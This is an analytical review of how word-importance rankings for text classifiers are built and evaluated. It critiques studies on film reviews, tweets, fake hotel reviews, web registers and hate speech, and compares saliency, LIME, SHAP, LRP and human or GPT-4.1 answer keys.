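For the second experiment, Yuan and colleagues collected tweets with the hashtags #sexism and #racism from November 2015 to April 2016 and labelled each tweet by its hashtag. They kept only tweets of more than ten words. They removed the hash signs but left the words, so every tweet labelled as sexism-related still contained the word "sexism", and a classifier could sort the tweets perfectly by checking for that one word.

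Two experts marked the discrimination-related words in 300 of the tweets, 150 from each class. The researchers trained and tested on these 300 with five-fold cross-validation, so each training run used only 240 tweets.

| Method | Top-1 precision | Top-3 precision | Top-5 precision | Top-5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score vector, average pooling | 99.65 | 72.80 | 50.14 | 85.34 |
| Score vector, max pooling | 98.99 | 71.48 | 50.33 | 86.41 |
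| TF-IDF-softmax | 82.00 | 65.56 | 49.87 | 79.41 |
| Saliency, max pooling | 50.84 | 40.63 | 32.12 | 44.87 |
| TF-IDF | 11.33 | 8.44 | 7.80 | 14.01 |

A top-1 precision of 99.65% is about one error in 300 tweets. But a program that always picked the hashtag word would make no errors if the experts marked "sexism" and "racism" wherever they appeared. They probably did, since the paper gives both as examples of discrimination-related words. The leak would also help explain why TF-IDF did so badly. Within each class, it gives the hashtag word its lowest weight because every tweet contains that word.

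Ten example tweets, each listed with its top five words from the average-pooled score vector, complicate this explanation. The hashtag word is among the five in every tweet but ranks first in only one. The top-ranked words in the others include "Hostility", "Africa", "Bikini" and "violence". However, these examples appear to come from a network trained on a larger set of 20,000 tweets, which gave it more chance to learn other words. The experts marked about three words per tweet, and they are very unlikely to have included words like "Bikini" 299 times out of 300. With 240 training tweets, the hashtag word more likely ranked first most of the time.

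Even so, the leak can't explain the whole result. Suppose the experts marked the hashtag word in every tweet and both methods always ranked it in their top three. The average-pooled score vector had 2.18 marked words in its top three on average, which leaves 1.18 for the other two places, a precision of 59%. TF-IDF-softmax had 1.97, which leaves 0.97, a precision of 48%. The score vector still leads, though by less if TF-IDF-softmax sometimes missed the hashtag word. The same calculation for the top five gives 38% and 37%, so the lead disappears there, as it did with film reviews.

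Removing the two words before training would have settled the matter, and so would removing them from the answer key.

Yuan and colleagues then used the 20,000 tweets to build a dictionary for each method from the 100 words that appeared most often in its top-5 lists. The dictionary from the average-pooled score vector shared 58% of its words with the TF-IDF-softmax dictionary and 36% with each of the TF-IDF and saliency dictionaries. They computed saliency on the max-pooling network, so the two dictionaries in that comparison differ in both network and scoring method. They don't report how much the two kinds of score vector overlapped, or how much the words would change if they retrained the same network, so it is hard to tell whether 58% is low.

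The hashtag word tops the lists of every method except TF-IDF, for both classes. Many of the tweets collected for sexism were evidently pornographic advertising, since the ten most frequent words with average-pooled score vectors include "horny", "chat" and "cybersex". For racism, several methods list "mecca" and "opposes", and TF-IDF adds "prophet" and "muhammad", perhaps because many accounts repeated the same message. The lists are useful for finding such flaws in the dataset, but anyone who wanted a dictionary for detecting sexist tweets would have to remove the advertising words by hand.

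### Hotel reviews without an answer key

The hotel reviews came from *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011). The researchers collected 400 five-star reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid online workers a dollar each to write 400 fake ones. The workers had to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a convincing review written as if by a guest.

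Yuan and colleagues had no list of words that mark a review as fake, so they judged the rankings by reading them. They show only the max-pooled version of their own method. Again, these are the five most frequent words:

| Method | Fake reviews | Genuine reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Score vector, max pooling | hotel, room, great, comfortable, like | floor, bathroom, large, small, location |
| TF-IDF-softmax | chicago, husband, visit, amazing, family | floor, bathroom, location, large, small |
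| Saliency, max pooling | experience, family, spa, husband, luxury | floor, large, small, reviews, rate |
| TF-IDF | hotel, room, hilton, great, rock | hotel, great, really, large, service |

They concluded that fake reviews use general words and strong adjectives, while genuine ones use more nouns and moderate words. They also took the number of strong words in their list for fake reviews as a sign that the method works. But this assumes that strong words mark fake reviews, which is what they were supposed to be using the ranking to find out.

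The TF-IDF-softmax list supports a different but equally plausible account. Its words for fake reviews are about the writer's companions and the occasion for the trip. Ott and colleagues explained their own classifier in a similar way, saying that people who invent a stay have trouble with spatial details, so they write about things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation.

The order of the methods changes if they are judged against the 15 features that counted most towards "fake" in the paper's best classifier. Six of the ten words from TF-IDF-softmax are among those features, compared with five from saliency, three from the score vector and two from TF-IDF. This test favours TF-IDF-softmax because both rely on linear classifiers, but the paper's preference for strong adjectives similarly favours the score vector. The two methods also disagree about "great", which the score vector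 lists as a sign of a fake review and TF-IDF-softmax as a sign of a genuine one, and a reader could defend either interpretation.

Reading the lists is an especially weak test for this task, because people can't do the task well themselves. Ott and colleagues asked three students to judge 160 of the reviews. Their accuracy was 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1%, and only the best did significantly better than guessing. They also hardly agreed with one another. Linear classifiers reached nearly 90%. The students either didn't notice what the classifiers relied on or didn't know what it meant. A list that matches a reader's idea of a fake review may therefore omit the words that made the classifier more accurate than the reader.

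Ott and colleagues provide some independent evidence on the adjectives. They trained another classifier only on how often each part of speech occurred, and it was 73.0% accurate. Superlative adjectives counted clearly towards "fake", which fits the idea that fake reviews exaggerate. Ordinary adjectives and common nouns had weights close to zero, which gives little support to the contrast between adjectives and nouns.

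Yuan and colleagues also trained a network with two-word filters and show one fake and one genuine review. The top phrases include "luxurious atmosphere" and "upscale aesthetic" in the fake review, and "PriceLine room" and "Thursday night" in the genuine one. The phrases differ strikingly, but they come from only two of the 800 reviews.

### What the saliency baseline left out

Yuan and colleagues conclude that saliency captures much less information about the relevant words than the softmax weights do. Their saliency baseline was an unsigned gradient, without the multiplication by the word vector that turns a gradient into an estimate of a word's contribution, so its poor results are limited evidence against gradient-based methods in general.

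The unsigned version makes more sense for images, where it originated. A pixel usually has three colour channels on a common scale, and Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among them. A word vector in this experiment has 300 entries that don't share a scale. Yuan and colleagues say only that they looked for high absolute values, but don't explain how they combined the 300 values into one score.

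Researchers had already adapted the method to text. Yuan and colleagues cite the film-review summaries of Denil and colleagues, who scored a sentence by multiplying the gradient by the sentence's vector. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derive the corresponding score for a word. They represent word $j$ of the dictionary by a list $e$ with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, so that its word vector is $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{W}e$, where $\mathbf{W}$ has one column $\mathbf{w}_j$ for each word. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss $L$ (the training error) with respect to the word itself is

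$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j,$$

the dot product of the gradient with the word vector. They then take the absolute value, so their saliency is gradient times input without the sign.

In a network with one-word filters, average pooling, ReLU and no constants, gradient times input ranks the words of a text exactly as the score vector does. If Yuan and colleagues had multiplied the gradient by the word vector and kept the sign, their average-pooled saliency baseline would have roughly tied with the winning method, and any difference would have come from the network's constants or a different activation function. The gap between 17.52% and 66.80% therefore doesn't show that gradients contain less information than softmax weights.

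The architecture also explains why average-pooled saliency did so badly. With average pooling, a word's gradient is the sum of one term for each filter it activates, and these terms are the same for every word, so the gradients of different words are often similar in length. With max pooling, a word has a gradient only if it has the highest value for some filter, which picks out the more distinctive words. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the max-pooling network's better classification accuracy. Its advantage on MR was only 1.5 points, which seems too small to explain the 12-point gap between the two saliency baselines.

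The saliency word lists also show the effect of ignoring the sign. "Not" is the most frequent word for positive film reviews and is on the list for negative ones too. In the hotel experiment, "wife" is on the lists for both fake and genuine reviews.

### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported result is that score vectors rank a sentiment word first much more often than TF-IDF-softmax does. The margin on film reviews is too large for the problems with the answer key to explain. The evidence that score vectors find more of the relevant words is much weaker, since the top-5 results are nearly equal for film reviews and, after allowing for the hashtag, for tweets.

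The experiments also don't show why score vectors did better. Yuan and colleagues credit the convolution, but one-word filters can't use context, so the ready-made word vectors are a likelier reason. The networks were also better classifiers, with 76.87% accuracy on MR for average pooling against 73.92% for TF-IDF-softmax, and 81.23% against 75.04% on SST. Comparing the score vectors with a linear classifier on the average of the same word vectors would have tested whether the filters improved the ranking.

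Average pooling beat max pooling by 6 points on MR and 3 on SST for the top word, although the max-pooling networks classified slightly more accurately. This conflicts with the paper's suggestion that better classification goes with better word identification. On the tweets, the two pooling methods differed by about two tweets out of 300. Yuan and colleagues attribute max pooling's weaker results to its discarding too much information, but the max-pooling network may have learned the right words, and its scores may have been distorted by filter values that never reached the output. Scoring only the values that max pooling selected would have tested this.

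The saliency result holds for unsigned gradients in this architecture and is little evidence about gradient methods in general. The researchers did not test in any of the three experiments whether removing a top-ranked word changed the prediction, so even the film-review result is evidence about which words express sentiment, not which words the network used.

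## Word lists for whole classes, and how far models agree on them

Yuan and colleagues built their film-review lists by counting how often each word ranked in a text's top five. Other ways of combining scores from single texts into a list for a whole class can put the same words in a completely different order.

### From single texts to a class list

Besides counting top-five appearances, researchers rank a class's words in three ways. Horn and colleagues add up each word's scores over all the texts of the class. Arras and colleagues use the highest score a word reaches in any text. Others average a word's scores over the texts that contain it.

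Suppose a classifier scores four words in 500 positive reviews. "Great" appears in 160 reviews and scores 2 each time, "superb" appears in 40 and scores 3, and "zingy" appears once and scores 5. "The" appears in 450 reviews, scoring 0 in 350 of them, 1 in 99, and 4 in one. Any score above zero puts a word in a review's top five.

| Word | Top-5 appearances | Sum | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
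| great | 160 | 320 | 2 | 2 |
| superb | 40 | 120 | 3 | 3 |
| the | 100 | 103 | 4 | 0.23 |
| zingy | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each rule gives a different order. Counting and summing favour frequent words, while taking the highest score or the average favours rare ones. Taking the highest score also ranks a common word highly if it scores high in a single odd text.

Noise makes these biases worse. If a word has no real effect and its scores are random errors around zero, their sum over $n$ texts typically grows as $\sqrt{n}$ and their average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the rarest words tend to have the most extreme averages. *TopEx* (2023) takes absolute values before adding, so the errors can't cancel and the sum grows as $n$. Its alternative score divides this sum by the word's count, which favors rare words again.

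One correction is to pretend that every word has a few extra appearances with a score of zero. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) does this with ranks. A phrase that reaches the top $k$ in $m$ texts, with ranks $r_1,\dots,r_m$, gets

$$\frac{1}{m+k}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

Suppose "superb" and "zingy" always rank first, "great" always ranks second, and "the" ranks fifth except in an occasional review, where it ranks first. With $k=5$, "superb" scores 0.89, "great" 0.48, "the" 0.20 and "zingy" 0.17. This order is more sensible than any in the table.

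Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, propose another correction, for a method called Anchor. Anchor marks a word if the classifier nearly always keeps its prediction when that word stays in place and a language model replaces others. If a review would stay positive under almost any rewriting, even "the" passes this test. Mor and colleagues therefore assume that only a share $\alpha$ of the marked words are genuine, and that the rest are distributed like unmarked words. If a word makes up a share $a$ of the marked words and a share $b$ of the unmarked ones, its estimated share $q$ of the genuine ones satisfies

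$$a = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{a-(1-\alpha)b}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a word that makes up 2% of the marked words and 5% of the others scores −1%, while one that makes up 1% of the marked words and none of the others scores 2%. A word that appears only once scores close to zero. "Christmas" was one of the words that most favoured "spam" for a BERT classifier that detects spam among Amazon reviews of toys and games.

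A class's word list also depends on which texts are used to build it. Mor and colleagues use the texts that the classifier assigned to the class, correctly or not, while Arras and colleagues use every test text, including those from other classes. A list based only on correct predictions can't show which words cause the classifier's mistakes.

### Keeping the words that survive retraining

A class list can also change when someone retrains the same model. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, made this variation part of their method. They used XLM-R, a transformer that other researchers had trained on text in many languages, to sort English web pages by register, meaning the kind of text. The eight classes included how-to pages, lyrics, discussions and transcripts of speech. For each class, they built the list as follows:

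1. Split 38,760 pages at random, with about two thirds for training and the rest for validation. Give XLM-R a new, randomly initialised output layer and train it on the larger part.
2. Classify the validation pages and compute integrated gradients for each predicted class. Sum the scores within each token's vector and scale the results so that long and short pages are comparable. If a word consists of several tokens, take the highest token score.
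3. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words of each correctly classified page, and average each word's scores over pages.
4. Repeat the whole process 100 times. Keep a word only if step 3 selected it in more than 60% of the runs and it occurs in more than five pages.

Most of the lists make sense. The top words for discussions were "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer", and "recipe" and "tips" ranked high for how-to pages. On average, 82 of a class's top 100 words were on no other class's list. But some odd words passed the filter, such as "lollies", which was selected for narrative pages in 66% of the runs.

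No word passed for the Spoken class. XLM-R recognised this class poorly, with an average F1 score of 26% and a standard deviation of 27 points. The figures would be almost exactly the same if half of the runs never recognised the class and the other half scored 53%. If so, no word could have been selected in more than about half of the runs, however typical of speech it was. The empty list would then reflect unreliable training, which a developer could see more clearly from the F1 scores.

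*Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022) extended the method and raised the threshold to 70%, and the Spoken list was still empty. Without the filter, the top ten words for pages that describe information included "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "gerald". Nine of the ten had been selected in only one run out of 100, and the tenth, "colin", in three. The first word to pass the filter was "abstract", in 45th place. Collecting 100 stable words per class required going down to rank 22,940 on average.

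They take this as a sign that the scores are unstable. But some of the effect must come from the averaging, because a word with only one score, and a high one, keeps that score as its average. Summing the scores would have moved most of these words far down the list without retraining. The filter removes them either way, but the rank of 22,940 is weak evidence of how much the scores of common words change between runs.

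The extended study also included two baselines. One averaged the TF-IDF values of each class's pages, and the other was a linear SVM trained on the same random splits, with its own filter for stable words. The table shows three measures of the top 100 words.

| Method | Words on only one class's list | Coverage | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R with integrated gradients | 82.57% | 10.08% | 44.27% |
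| Linear SVM | 91.43% | 10.53% | 39.94% |
| TF-IDF | 29.86% | 10.37% | 43.92% |

Coverage is the share of the 100 words listed for a class that appear on an average page of that class. Such a page contains about ten of them. Distinctiveness measures how much lower this share is on pages outside the class. For XLM-R, those pages contain between five and six of the words.

The SVM did better on two of the three measures, even though Rönnqvist and colleagues had tuned their own method's settings on the same measures. It also classified nearly as well, with an overall F1 score of 65% against 68% for XLM-R. Most of the words TF-IDF selects appear in more than one class's list, which fits its tendency to give uninformative words high values everywhere. The measures are evidence about which lists describe the classes well, but they don't test whether XLM-R used the words.

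The SVM's words were also more stable. Its top 100 words had been selected in 92% of the runs on average, compared with 74% for XLM-R. The XLM-R figure is surprisingly low, since every word on its lists had passed a threshold of 70% and many of the top words had reached over 95%. Counting the empty Spoken list as zero would explain it, and the average for the other seven classes would then be about 85%. Some difference is to be expected anyway, because a linear SVM always reaches the same solution from the same training data, while XLM-R's result also depends on its random starting values. The SVM could also select 1,000 words per class in each run, which makes it easier for a word to be selected every time.

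XLM-R's lists also had more names, such as "reuters", "nba" and "zlatan" for narrative pages, while the SVM's had slightly more function words, such as "we" and "or". Corpus linguists usually prefer lists with fewer function words, but Rönnqvist and colleagues note that many of those on the baselines' lists match known differences between registers. XLM-R's lists also included "wordpress" and "flickr" for narrative pages and the weekdays from "monday" to "thursday" for opinion. These words probably come from page footers and datelines, so a developer might want to remove such text before training.

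Retraining can also change attribution scores in speech classifiers. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared models trained on the same recordings with different random seeds. The models gave the same label to the vast majority of recordings, but their attribution scores for the same recording usually agreed poorly.

### Equally accurate classifiers with different lists

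Arras and colleagues compared a linear SVM with a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on twenty topics. They trained both on 11,314 posts and tested them on 7,532 later ones. The SVM classified 80.10% of the test posts correctly, and the best network, which had two-word filters, classified 80.19% correctly. They computed the words' LRP scores for a chosen class in every test post and listed the 30 words with the highest scores.

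For the space newsgroup, the network's list begins with "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA". The SVM's list includes the names "pat" (7th), "henry" (13th) and "nicho" (20th). In the medical newsgroup, the SVM ranked "she" 20th. Some of the network's top words never appear in the training posts. Only the network could score them, because it uses pretrained word vectors.

The names were good clues in the training data. "Henry" occurs there 201 times, 79.1% of them in the space newsgroup, and "Nicho" occurs in nine posts, all about space. If the SVM relied on the names of people who post in a newsgroup, a faithful list has to include those names. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is better at identifying relevant words, a judgement they describe as subjective. They are judging how plausible the words look, and "henry" may be the most useful word on the list for someone checking the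 SVM.

The rank of "she", however, depends on how the list was made. One medical post contains the word 18 times. The SVM has one feature per word, so all 18 occurrences add to a single score. The class list uses each word's highest score in any post, so this one post is enough to put "she" on the list. The network scores each occurrence separately, and max pooling gives each filter's credit to only one position. Averaging over posts would probably have removed "she" from the SVM's list.

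### The explanatory power index

To compare the two models with a number, Arras and colleagues proposed an explanatory power index. It measures how well the word scores summarise a post:

1. Compute word scores for the class that the model predicted.
2. Turn each post into a summary vector. For the network, multiply each word's vector by its score and add up the results: $\mathbf{d} = \sum_t R_t\,\mathbf{x}_t$. For the SVM, use the list of word scores itself, with one entry per word in the vocabulary.
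3. Scale all summary vectors to the same length and split the test posts into two halves. Classify each post in one half by a vote among the $K$ most similar posts in the other half, using their true topics.
4. Average the accuracy over ten random splits and report the result for the best $K$.

A finer version for the network gives each entry $x_{i,t}$ of a word vector its own LRP score $R_{i,t}$, so that $d_i = \sum_t R_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}$. The table shows the main results.

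| Scores used for the summary | Index |
|---|---|
| Network, LRP, one score per vector entry | 0.8076 |
| SVM, LRP | 0.7978 |
| Network, LRP, one score per word | 0.7847 |
| TF-IDF values, one entry per word | 0.7592 |
| TF-IDF values, multiplied by word vectors | 0.6816 |

The network leads the SVM by about one percentage point, a difference significant only at the 10% level. This lead also depends on the finer version, which contains more information than any word ranking. When each word has one score, as in a top-k list, the SVM is ahead. The index therefore doesn't support the claim that the network's word rankings are better.

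A more basic problem with the test is that the scores depend on the predicted class, so the summary vectors can reveal the prediction. Suppose a sham method ignored the text and always returned the name of the predicted class as the only relevant word. All posts with the same prediction would have identical summary vectors, and the vote would nearly always go to the predicted class. The index would be about 0.80, the classifier's accuracy, even though the method showed nothing about which words mattered. TF-IDF scores lower partly because it has no access to the prediction.

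Comparing two methods on the same network is fairer because both use the same predicted class. LRP scored 0.8076 against 0.7993 for squared gradients with one score per vector entry, and 0.7847 against 0.7767 with one score per word. A nearest-neighbour test can show that one set of scores picks out topical words slightly better than another, but not whether the classifier used those words, so Arras and colleagues also ran deletion tests.

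### The same label for different reasons

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared word rankings from more kinds of model. They trained a linear SVM, XGBoost (a large set of decision trees), an LSTM (a recurrent network) and BERT on Yelp reviews, the film-review sentences of SST, and the genuine and fake reviews from Ott and colleagues. For each model, they computed LIME and SHAP scores as well as a built-in score: the size of a word's weight for the SVM, the improvement from splitting on the word for XGBoost, and the attention the word received for the LSTM and BERT.

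The measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. Two top-10 lists with five words in common score 5/15, or 0.33. As an example, the table counts the words that two models' top-10 lists have in common for one favourable Yelp review of a burrito restaurant.

| Models | Built-in scores | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 6 | 7 |
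| SVM and LSTM | 5 | 6 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 4 | 5 |
| LSTM and BERT | 5 | 4 |
| SVM and BERT | 1 | 3 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 1 | 4 |

With built-in scores, the only word all four models share is "quick". BERT's list includes the full stop. On all three datasets, the SVM and XGBoost were more similar to each other than to the neural networks, whichever scoring method Lai and colleagues used. For the top one or two words on SST, the built-in scores of XGBoost and the LSTM agreed less often than random picks would have.

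The models usually agreed more on which words mattered when the words were scored with LIME or SHAP instead of the models' built-in scores, especially with LIME. This is partly because the built-in scores measure different things, so an SVM weight and an attention value may differ because of the scoring method as well as the model. LIME applies one definition to every model, so any remaining disagreement is better evidence that the models use different words.

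On SST, the SVM and the LSTM generally agreed on the important words when they predicted the same label. They didn't on the fake reviews with any of the three scoring methods, or on Yelp with LIME. In some cases, the overlap was lower when the predictions matched than when they differed. Shorter lists didn't consistently increase the overlap, and the models often disagreed even on the single most important word.

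The overlap was mostly lower for longer texts. Chance explains part of this. Two random picks of five words share 1.25 words on average when the review has 20 words, but only 0.19 when it has 135. Longer reviews also give models more ways to reach the same label. If a review contains "fresh", "favorite" and "quick", a classifier may need only one of those words to predict the label.

Later studies with other kinds of data support this explanation. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that when no single feature dominates a label, different families of classifiers reach the same decisions using different sets of features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.73 among three closely related tree-based methods, but only 0.40 to 0.43 between tree-based models and logistic regression, a linear classifier. A ranking thus describes one trained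 model, and another model with the same accuracy and predictions may need a different ranking.

Lai and colleagues also found that the important words varied more across reviews for the LSTM and BERT than for XGBoost. A short class list therefore probably covers more of the words behind XGBoost's predictions than of those behind the neural networks' predictions.

### One model, several methods

Disagreement between methods on the same model is harder to accept, because there is only one model to describe. In the "eastwood" example from Bastings and colleagues, LIME and gradient times input ranked the word lowest, while gradient length ranked it highest.

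These results may conflict less than they seem to. Gradient length is never negative, but gradient times input and LIME scores can be, so the word they rank last can be the one that counts most strongly against the class. If that is true of "eastwood", all three methods mark the word as important, and sorting by absolute value would show this. Alternatively, the scores may differ because the methods measure different things.

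Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative only if the methods measure the same thing, use the same reference input and alter the text in the same way. Most reported disagreements don't meet this condition. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the text into the same units, then comparing how the methods define a word's absence. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so better methods won't remove every disagreement.

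Recent transformers show similar differences. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) applied five methods to a transformer that sorted medical abstracts into five categories without training on the task. The methods were SHAP, LIME, gradient times input, attention times its gradient, and occlusion, which masks one token at a time. All five ranked tokens by absolute value, so differences in sign can't explain the disagreement. The average Jaccard index between top-20 lists was 0.27, equivalent to two methods sharing eight or nine of their 20 tokens.

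Agreement ranged from 0.33 for an abstract about a tumour to 0.17 for one in a vague "general" category, which the model recognised only 6% of the time. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that agreement rises with the model's accuracy, and that low agreement could warn of unreliable predictions. But they compared the methods on only one abstract per category, and the model had classified all five correctly. Differences between the texts could explain the result equally well. The pattern also has an exception, since the methods agreed slightly less on heart disease than on digestive disease, although the model recognised heart disease more often.

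*PLEX* (2025) reports higher agreement for emotion detection with large language models. Its scores, which don't require running the model on altered texts, gave the same top word as LIME nearly 80% of the time. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose again as the lists grew longer. Any two rankings of the words in a short text will overlap more as the lists approach the length of the text, and will overlap completely once they include every word, so the rise need not reflect the growing consensus that *PLEX* sees in it.

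Methods can agree on wrong scores because they can share a weakness. For example, LIME and LRP both assign importance to suppressor variables. But agreement on an unexpected word is worth following up. In an abstract about children's recovery after speech surgery, the only token selected by all five methods that Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues tested was "flap", a surgical term that few readers would connect with the correct category, diseases of the nervous system.

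## Judging rankings by human word lists and user tests

Researchers often judge a word list by comparing it with a set of words that people consider important for the class. "Flap" would probably count as an error by this standard, even though five methods selected it. Other researchers instead test whether the highlighted words help people with a task, such as predicting what the classifier will do.

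### The argument for a human answer key

The case for an answer key has three steps:

1. People know which words mark a class. Anyone who reads film reviews can tell that "dull" is a bad sign.
2. An accurate classifier has learned the class, so it relies on those words.
3. A good explanation of the classifier should therefore rank those words highest.

People know which words express sentiment, but nobody could write a reliable list of the words that mark the fake hotel reviews, because people can hardly recognise those reviews.

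The claim that the classifier relies on the same words is weaker still. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a neural network that treated "quentin" and "clint" as signs of a positive film review because of the particular reviews in its training data. Suppose a classifier relies on "quentin" alone and is given the sentence "quentin directs a charming funny film". A faithful ranking puts "quentin" first and gives every other word zero. If the human word list contains only "charming" and "funny", the ranking's top word is scored as wrong. A program that ignored the classifier and looked up each word in a sentiment dictionary would get a perfect score, even if the classifier's weights were random.

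High accuracy doesn't rule out such shortcuts, because the test texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts. Even without shortcuts, one key can't match every classifier, since the four models that Lai and colleagues compared had different top words for the same review. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) point out in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* that a mismatch with the key may mean that the explanation method is poor, that the model is inaccurate, or that the model uses different evidence than people do. We can't tell which without knowing which words the model used, and the key was supposed to help us find that out.

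The argument for scoring a ranking against a human word list is much stronger when the aim is to build a dictionary, as it was for Yuan and colleagues, than when it is to audit a model. The word "quentin" doesn't belong in a dictionary of praise, even if the ranking faithfully reflects the classifier. The comparison tests the classifier and the scoring method together, which is reasonable because either could put wrong words in the dictionary. But the list contains only words that people have already thought of, so a useful new word counts as an error. Recall is therefore a safer measure than precision, and a person can check the unfamiliar words by hand.

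### Sentiment lexicons

The easiest way to judge a ranking is to compare it with a published list of positive and negative words, like the one used for the 2017 results on film reviews. Such a list covers thousands of words and works for any collection of reviews without further annotation.

A lexicon ignores context, but "unpredictable" is praise for a plot and not for a car's brakes. Negation causes errors more often. In "not good", "not" makes the phrase negative, but sentiment lists normally leave it out and list "good" as positive. A method that correctly picks "not" therefore loses a point. This probably happened in the 2017 comparison, where "not" was among the most frequent top words for negative reviews with both versions of the score vector.

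### Passages marked by annotators

Annotators can take context into account if they mark the important words in each text. Mohseni and Ragan (2018) built an early benchmark of this kind, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, from people's annotations of texts and images. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets with human-marked passages. Their texts range from pairs of short sentences to medical articles of nearly 5,000 tokens.

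Marked passages also introduce errors. Annotators may stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, so a method can lose points for choosing an equally good word that they left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for more complete marking of some test texts. In most of the datasets, people marked whole sentences, so even "the" counts as correct if it is in a marked sentence. Annotators also disagree. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets with figures.

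DeYoung and colleagues say that a match with the passages people marked shows plausibility, not that the model relied on those words. Their results support the distinction. For each dataset, they scored words with attention, gradients and LIME on the same BERT-based network. The table compares two measures. The first is agreement with the marked passages, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when marked words are near the top of the ranking. The second is the average fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top-ranked words.

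| Dataset | Measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Agreement | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| Film reviews | Fall after deletion | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Common-sense questions | Agreement | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| Common-sense questions | Fall after deletion | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Sentence pairs | Agreement | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |
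| Sentence pairs | Fall after deletion | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

For film reviews and common-sense questions, ranking the three methods by agreement with the human passages gave the opposite order to ranking them by the deletion test. For sentence pairs, the two orders were the same. On the questions, LIME matched the human passages less well than random scores did, yet deleting its top-ranked words had the largest effect. The deletion test may favour LIME, which also works by removing words, but agreement with the human passages is not a dependable substitute for that test.

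Hate speech is a harder case because people disagree about the labels. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three crowdworkers classified each one as hateful, offensive or normal. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale similar to kappa, and 919 posts received three different labels. For each hateful or offensive post, two or three workers then highlighted words that could justify the majority label, about 5.5 of 23 tokens on average. These workers had not always classified the post themselves, so some may have been justifying a label they would not have chosen.

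If a post's label is wrong, the list of words that people highlighted to explain it is wrong too. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with the labels of 597 out of 1,922 HateXplain posts. Two researchers reviewed these 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels to be problematic, or 17% of the whole sample. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, but posts with that label have no highlighted words. The researchers reviewed only the disagreements, so other posts may also be mislabelled. Researchers still use the highlighted words as ground truth, for example in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

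A model can also learn to match the words that people highlighted. Mathew and colleagues trained a recurrent network to direct its attention to those words, and agreement between its attention and the human highlights rose from 0.643 to 0.841, the highest figure in the study. Agreement measured with LIME scores rose only from 0.650 to 0.685, and deleting the words with the most attention had almost the same effect as before. The words behind the predictions had therefore probably changed much less than the attention had.

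The same training raised BERT's accuracy from 69.0% to 69.8%, the best in the study, but lowered the agreement of its attention from 0.778 to 0.626. The recurrent network with the highest agreement was only 62.9% accurate. These results don't fit well with the argument that a more accurate classifier should rely more on the words people would choose.

### Keys written by a language model

A language model can quickly write a reference word list for a new collection of texts, both selecting and ranking the words. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to rank up to 20 words in each text by their importance for the label, leaving out function words of little interest. The texts were product reviews, posts with real or fake news, and posts from HateXplain.

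To check GPT-4.1's rankings, two experienced annotators ranked the words of 100 texts from each dataset. Rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the lists and is 1 when they are identical, ranged from 0.61 to 0.72 between the two annotators and from 0.54 to 0.70 between the annotators and GPT-4.1. The lowest figures for GPT-4.1 were on hate speech. By this measure, GPT-4.1's rankings were nearly as close to the annotators' rankings as those were to each other.

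The key still contains strange choices. For a positive review of a GPS device, it lists "best", "great", "gift", "husband" and "gps", although the last two express no praise. The key also shares the basic weakness of human keys, because GPT-4.1 had no information about how the classifiers worked. Joshi and colleagues used the same key for three language models.

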